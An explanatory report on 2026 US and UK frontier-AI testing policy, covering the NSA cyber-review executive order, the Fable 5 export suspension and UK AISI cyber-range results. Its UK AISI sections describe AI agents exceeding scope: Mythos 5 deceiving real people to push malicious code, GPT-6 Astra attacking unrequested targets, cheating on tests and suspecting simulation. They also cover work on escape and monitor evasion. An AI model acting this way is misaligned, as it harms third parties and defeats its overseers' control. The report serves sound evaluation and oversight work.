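Both CAISI and Anthropic had reasons to keep working together despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon was a customer arguing over what it could do with the models, while CAISI needed to know what they were capable of, whether or not the government bought anything from Anthropic. Mythos had alarmed the administration enough to make it consider mandatory reviews, so this was a bad time to lose access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic uses outside tests to support its claims about risk, and refusing them would have made it easier for the Pentagon to call the company a security problem. Neither side is known to have given these reasons publicly. NIST did not say when Anthropic accepted the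 new terms, so the company may have done so before the March designation and kept to them afterwards.

The Defense Department and the NSA, which is part of it, belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, and their staff may take part in CAISI's evaluations. Pentagon experts could therefore test a model that their own department has been told to stop using. It is unclear whether the phase-out makes an exception for testing.

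## The June 2026 executive order and the classified cyber test

The agreements of May 2026 kept government testing of new models at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's agency for electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which models qualify.

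### Why an administration opposed to regulation issued the order

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). An attacker with such a model could break into a bank or hospital before anyone had written a patch.

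The administration's first ideas went further than the final order in one respect. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that officials were considering requiring the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had held two meetings the week before, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups.

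Later that month, officials were planning a voluntary scheme in which developers would share models before deployment and the NSA might run classified tests, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The White House called off the signing on 21 May. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) mentions internal disagreements over the timing of certain provisions. The length of the review may have been one of the points in dispute. Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk* describes the delayed version as a voluntary 90-day review, while the final order allows up to 30 days. The 90-day figure is uncertain because Traders Union is a financial news site, not a first-hand source on White House drafts. But Nextgov and Traders Union both describe the May draft as voluntary, which suggests that the late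 changes were not about whether companies could refuse.

Trump avoided an open reversal of policy by presenting the order as a cybersecurity measure. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, then acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Section 2 directs agencies to harden federal systems, set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order therefore treats a model that is good at hacking as both a danger and a tool that defenders should have early.

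### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 deals with new models. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce two things.

The first is a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials must also set a threshold score, and a model that reaches it can be designated a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored.

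The second is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order allows access for up to 30 days before developers plan to release a covered model "to other trusted partners". *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) points out that this differs from public release, but reporters have often misdescribed the period. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, links the 30 days to a model's public release. A developer may give a model to partners weeks before selling it to the public, or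 may never sell it to the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five, and it does not have to wait for evaluators to finish.

The order divides the work as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the benchmark, threshold and framework | The Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA director; the Department of Homeland Security, through the head of its cybersecurity agency (CISA) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST's director |
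| Whether a model is covered | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War |
| Whether to give the government access | The developer | Nobody |
| Which trusted partners get early access | The developer and the government together | Not specified |

"Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department. The Commerce Department, which had run pre-deployment testing since 2024, has only a consulting role in the design, and the NSA director is not required to consult it about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI. The same month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test findings (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*).

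The sentence that empowers the NSA director is badly drafted. It gives him the power to make "such a determination", but the only determination mentioned before it is the choice of threshold. Most readers think it lets him decide whether each model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as letting him both choose the threshold and decide whether each model is covered.

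Developers can decline to take part, but the NSA may still assess their models. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that there is "no opting-out" of the NSA's oversight, because the order requires the agency to run the benchmark whether or not a company volunteers. The NSA could do this with any model it can buy or download, but it would need the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

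Hacking is the only capability that counts toward the threshold. Section 3 does not mention biology, chemistry or loss-of-control risk, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the NSA's benchmark does not help with that work. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which comes closer to addressing loss of control. The Congressional Research Service notes that it requires the AI systems security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement applies to systems the agencies use themselves and does not require anyone to test new commercial models.

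### An imaginary model goes through the process

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 May and to the public on 1 June.

For example, a developer might ask the government on 1 March whether its model is covered, though it isn't required to ask. Government evaluators would then run the classified benchmark during March, which requires some access to the model. The order does not explain how they would get that access at this stage, or whether the time they have it counts toward the 30 days.

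On 20 March the NSA director, after consulting the other officials, decides that the model is covered. The developer can offer the government access from 1 April, 30 days before its partners are due to get the model. During April, government staff examine the model, while the developer and the government settle the list of partners. The banks and power companies receive it on 1 May and start looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The public gets it on 1 June, two months after the government.

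If the evaluators find something alarming on 28 April, they can ask the developer to delay the release, but Section 3 gives them no power to require it. If they find nothing, the result applies only to the April version, which the developer may well change before June. If the NSA director had decided in March that the model was not covered, the 30-day access would not have applied, though CAISI could still have tested the model under any agreement it had with the developer.

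The process could affect release dates even though developers have no legal duty to wait. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, advises developers to consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release timetables.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic, one of the companies it hoped would volunteer under the order, to take two models off the market. Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It shut off both models for everyone because, as it later explained, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

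The Commerce Department issued the directive under its export control powers, according to Fortune (2026). The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. Under that law, Commerce can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly sent such notices by letter to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of this directive unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

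The suspension ended in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but that its letter mentioned no change to Fable 5's status. This resembled the executive order's early access for trusted partners, except that Anthropic needed permission. On 30 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline.

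The shutdown also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The suspension did not legally contradict the executive order. Section 3(c) states only that Section 3 does not authorise licensing, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. A developer can therefore refuse to give the NSA access without breaking any rule and still receive a letter from Commerce under those other laws.

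That possibility makes refusal riskier. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, warned that the order's review periods and trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". After Fable 5, developers have a more immediate reason to comply with informal requests. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI worked closely with the government before the model's debut on 9 July, according to Forlini.

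Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, however. It had worked with US agencies in the weeks before it launched Fable 5, when the voluntary framework did not yet exist. A company could reasonably conclude that early access reduces the chance of a surprise but does not guarantee protection.

The case may also be a poor guide to how the government would treat other developers. Anthropic was already in its dispute with the Pentagon, and Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled it out for that reason. Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a release. In this case they affected American customers only because Anthropic could not distinguish those customers from foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that developers evaluate whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.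 A developer with such controls could keep selling a model in the United States under a similar directive.

### The framework nobody outside has seen

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had completed the framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the official would not say what was in the final version. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official did not claim the framework was classified, but said the White House had no plan to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

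White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Press accounts name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those present. Forlini also mentions various smaller companies, while a source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were present when the framework came up. Fortune reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the White House announced no agreements.

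Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke to Axios. The table compares their account with the order.

| Subject | The order, 2 June | The framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
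| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Stage of development | "Under development" | As close to release as possible |
| Length of access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices review them |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
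| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

If this account is accurate, the framework could cover more risks than the order but applies to fewer models. The order counts only hacking, whereas "national security risks" could include biological weapons. But the framework apparently defines neither that phrase nor "state-of-the-art", so it is impossible to tell whether biological weapons are included. It more clearly excludes open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, and reportedly adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting those models after release.

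Axios did not specify whose employees would have limited access. Fortune took the limit to mean that a developer's own staff would have less access to the model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a model, which American testing agreements are not known to have done before.

Little has come out since. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In October the NSA, the American testing centre (by then called CAISSI) and other agencies issued guidance for organisations on preparing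 for AI incidents, which did not report on any model (NSA, 2026).

It is not known which models, if any, have gone through the framework. The government handled at least three new releases shortly before the framework was ready: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, Forlini reported. These cases show that developers were already sharing models with officials that summer, but not how the finished framework works.

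### Objections and replies

People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework a "rulebook" for protecting the public that could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Fortune reported. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

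The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on tests they had seen, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the guidelines are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts that officials have much to hide yet, because most AI safety expertise is in the private sector.

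These arguments are much weaker for the rest of the framework. The government could publish a general definition of a covered model, the names of participating companies or the rules for choosing partners without revealing any of the tests. If it still has little expertise, outside experts would also need to know more about the process to help.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside reviewer to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would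 be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

The NSA has also been trying out a version of Mythos to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One, which cites the New York Times. An agency that wants such models for its own operations has an interest in getting them early, and it might want to keep quiet about a flaw that it could exploit abroad. The order requires the framework to include limits on how the government uses a model, but the public cannot see those limits.

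Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to put a civilian agency in charge. She told Fortune that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The best argument against her position is that the NSA knows more about hacking than a civilian agency does, which was one of Clifford's arguments for government testing in 2023. That expertise is a reason to have the NSA run the tests, but not a strong reason to let it decide alone which models need them.

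The lack of criteria for trusted partners affects commerce as well as security. A bank that gets a powerful model early can fix its systems before attackers have the same tool, which gives it an advantage over competitors left off the list. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This would return some responsibility to the Commerce Department without disclosing anything about the benchmark.

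The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The August framework appears to have made the definition too narrow by leaving out open-weight models. These include some of the most capable Chinese models, whose makers were unlikely to volunteer anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models and that Washington was still negotiating restrictions on their use separately. That is a fair answer about China, but it does not explain why the government should skip testing an American open-weight model,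 which the developer cannot recall once people have downloaded it.

The administration's general defence of the voluntary approach is that it is faster than regulation. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process, according to Nextgov. He preferred a flexible structure that lets the government and companies exchange information and respond quickly. Legislation would certainly take longer than the 60 days officials took to write the framework. Speed is therefore an argument against passing a detailed law, but it doesn't justify keeping the framework secret, because the White House could update a published one just as quickly.

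Flexibility also doesn't address risks that arise before a developer is ready to share a model. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and an unreleased model was partly responsible, according to Fortune. The order's 30-day period is tied to a planned release to partners, and officials reportedly asked for versions close to launch. A developer could follow both the order and the framework and still run a dangerous model internally for months before the NSA saw it.

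## What the UK institute tested and found in 2026

In 2026 UK AISI resumed publishing scores for named models. Its best-known results came from cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out dozens of linked steps across several machines, as a real intruder would.

### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones" is a test that imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and UK AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

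Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so a higher limit would probably have helped. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the test did not show how well it could attack industrial systems.

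The Last Ones was an easy target because the network had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

UK AISI published its report on GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Digital Today. On the hardest set of stand-alone challenges, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Earlier that month, the institute had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the models, so these scores don't establish which model was better. UK AISI concluded that the recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one family of models,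 according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

In May, UK AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences well. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, their scores would differ by three or more over a third of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

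Both versions had the same name, so a developer can make a model noticeably more capable after a government test without announcing a new model.

The May post also shows that the institute was quickly running out of hard tests. UK AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the suite could no longer measure how capable such a model was.

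Some sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair point about the consequences. But the fact that GPT-5.5 finished the same cyber range does not show that the range was trivial, because every earlier model had failed to finish it.

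### Zero Energy

UK AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, "Zero Energy".

This range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and automated security software protects its machines. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not plant a route through the network. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details. UK AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research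 section, but not how to do it.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429 per success.

Some news reports gave a much shorter time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* gives a time of 5 hours 18 minutes and a cost of $50. These figures probably describe one fast run, since the median time was about three times as long.

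The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it on its first use. TRT Haber reported that staff had planned to use it for several months, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected it to last much longer. The models also did original security research during the test, something UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The institute can still use Zero Energy to show that a model is weaker than Astra, but not to measure how much stronger a later model is.

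UK AISI listed several reasons not to read too much into the result:

- The models had no safeguards. Customers get a version with protections against cyber misuse.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the attack. The only active defence was automated software.
- The designers had turned off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
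- The network was small and kept everything on its own premises, while most organisations now use cloud services.
- A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as the designers had intended.

The last of these is the most awkward because it means the models skipped part of the test. They still had to take over the research section, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so.

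Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or human direction could all have improved the results, which The Jakarta Post quotes it as calling "a floor, not a ceiling". MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which the institute had already warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times the token limit that the institute had set for each task in its May estimates.

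According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

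Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, also found that GPT-6 Astra was a large advance over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found clear limits that Zero Energy did not reveal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, about two to four times Sol's rates. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

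### Which results came from before release

UK AISI did not always say when it had received a model. The table covers its main results on named American models.

| Model | Test | Published | Result | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10 attempts | Yes, according to UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May | 6 of 10 | Unclear |
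| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unrequested attacks, in simulation | September | 60 of 499 runs | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December | Every completed run | Not stated; on sale since September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December | Every completed run | Probably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December | No runs | Not stated; on sale since July |

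Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so "before release" means little for that model. TRT Haber reported that OpenAI said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing itself may have taken place after release, and the results came out about two weeks after the model went on sale. Anyone deciding whether to use GPT-6 Astra had to wait almost three months for its Zero Energy result.

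### The July incident

In July one of UK AISI's cyber tests went wrong, and models under test acted against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). Staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on both, 122 times in total. They had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a real attacker would.

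On the morning of 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, the earliest from 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

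| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people to win approval for it. The agent also left material in public that later agents found and used. The actions were therefore not independent, and the counts don't show how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in general.

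A volunteer on the software project spotted the malicious code and rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that some actions had a limited effect and that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. The agents reached outside systems through the internet connection that staff had given them, and did not break out of the institute's isolated machines or attack its own systems.

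According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected the incident was a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. I find this hard to believe, because UK AISI designed the test and disclosed an incident that embarrassed it, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Criticism of the testing itself had more substance. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, wrote that the report showed how lax the safeguards around testing agents were.

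The institute accepted much of this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It relied on general security monitoring, which caught the problem after three days, and did not monitor the tests as they ran. Errors in the instructions also led agents in some runs to conclude that they could not solve the task by legitimate means. But those errors can't fully explain the problem, because Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed.

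The instructions were also incomplete. They named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not attack, but did not say how the agents could use the internet (OpenAI, 2026). UK AISI had not thought this necessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, agreed that a better prompt might have prevented this particular behaviour. But he argued in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that no one can write instructions that cover every case, because so much depends on context that the models don't understand. He still considered the tests essential.

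UK AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they thought they were in a fictional exercise. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that none of the models UK AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Eight months later, the institute called the July actions the clearest case it had seen of autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

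### The pause and the risks of testing

UK AISI stopped the related tests on the day it found the problem, cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The incident report sets out three changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and new controls limit where agents on a cyber range can connect.
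- Monitoring follows each test as it runs and can block an action that goes out of bounds.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved as intended.

On 1 October the institute announced that the paused tests would resume. It also published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It had also planned an independent review of the incident by METR.

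The pause lasted about nine weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it. This may partly explain why Astra's Zero Energy result came so late, although the range was also new. In the same period, developers withheld some new models from UK AISI for reasons unrelated to the pause. By 12 October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

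The incident showed that the usual way of testing can be dangerous. A model given tools and a difficult target, with its safeguards off, can do more damage than the version customers receive if it exceeds its instructions. Withholding a release does not reduce this risk, because the harm can happen during the test. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already launched by July, but evaluators test unreleased models under similar conditions.

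Isolation reduces the danger, but it can fail. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI also described one at Irregular, where staff had told the models that they had no internet access. A setup error had given them access, and a model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target. Models also reached real systems in the UK AISI case, where UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose.

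Isolation also makes tests less realistic, since attackers can use the internet. UK AISI has accepted some loss of realism by tightening its controls. Developers may tighten theirs too. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. That is sensible after two incidents, but UK AISI gets its models by agreement, so stricter conditions could prevent it from running some of its most informative tests.

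### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

After cases like the July incident, UK AISI built a conduct test that put models in a similar position on a simulated network. It ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Astra worked on difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had supposedly failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system.

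OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore greatly reduced the behaviour, as Schneier had suggested in July that they might, but did not eliminate it.

Astra also seemed to recognise that it might not be allowed to carry out these attacks. In a group of runs more likely to provoke them, its written reasoning always considered what it was allowed to do. It often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even in some cases where it had recognised them as automated.

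The main weakness of the test is that Astra often suspected a simulation, sometimes for good reasons. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But UK AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting. Real targets are therefore not much safer if a model attacks only what it claims is fake. The institute was running further experiments on this question when the card came out.

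This problem affects conduct tests generally. Apollo Research, a private group that also tested Astra before release, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it did not treat the low rates of bad behaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way.

UK AISI's second test of Astra's conduct had a more reassuring result. The institute had the model help with AI safety research inside a simulated AI company, to see whether it would sabotage the work unprompted. It found no sabotage and very few refusals, but warned that the two tests together covered only a small range of bad behaviour.

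OpenAI wrote in the same system card that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But on 28 September UK AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding rarely puts a model under the pressure of a nearly impossible hacking task. Without the outside test, readers of the card would have seen mostly comparisons that favoured Astra.

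OpenAI released the model despite UK AISI's unflattering findings. It published those findings on the day of release, which it had not done for o1 in 2024.

### How much of the work was about hacking

The ranges got most of the press attention, but they were only part of the institute's published work. UK AISI published 41 blog posts between 1 January and 26 October 2026. Based on their titles and summaries, the posts divide roughly as follows.

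| Subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models' conduct, human oversight and containment | 10 | Sabotage, cheating in tests, escape from isolated machines |
| Cyber attack and defence | 9 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, open-weight models |
| Partnerships, funding and policy | 8 | Agreements with Australia and Microsoft |
| Testing methods and tools | 6 | Effects of computing budgets |
| Effects on people and work | 4 | Flattery, productivity |
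| Biology and chemistry | 2 | Protein models |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | Automated jailbreaks |
| Fraud and other crime | 1 | Help with complex scams |

The list counts a short tool announcement the same as months of testing. Some posts could go in two rows, such as the July study of cheating, which found that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber tests. The list also leaves out any research published without a blog post. Still, about as many posts covered conduct and oversight, the subjects closest to the old word "safety", as covered hacking, so the list doesn't support the idea that UK AISI had become purely a cyber-testing body.

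The institute was already doing this kind of work before July. In November 2025 it had published a study of misalignment in Anthropic's models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In spring 2026 it tested whether agents could escape from isolated machines, and found that one agent inside its research platform could identify the institute by name. It also stress-tested the monitors that AI companies use on their models. A UK AISI evaluation mentioned in the Astra system card suggests that the tasks a model could do without written reasoning may have become about ten times as long. This makes oversight harder, because many monitors depend on that written reasoning.

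In February the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on alignment, announced its first 60 grants and a total of £27 million from the AI Security Institute and its partners. The institute says on its website that its evaluations cover risks to "national security and public safety", and it also lists work on safeguards, alignment and control.

UK AISI continued to test safeguards in 2026, but much of the evidence is in reports about particular models rather than in separate studies. The single post on safeguards presented an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which the summary does not name. UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 also included safeguards, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on UK AISI's safeguard tests.

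UK AISI also continued to study persuasion and other effects on people, though less of this work appeared on its blog. Its large study of how chatbots persuade people had appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In April 2026 its researchers found that the way users phrase a message affects how readily a model tells them what they want to hear (sycophancy). In June they published a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. A pilot study examined how much AI raises productivity in common work tasks. Bias, which Kyle had removed from the institute's remit in 2025, does not appear in any of the summaries.

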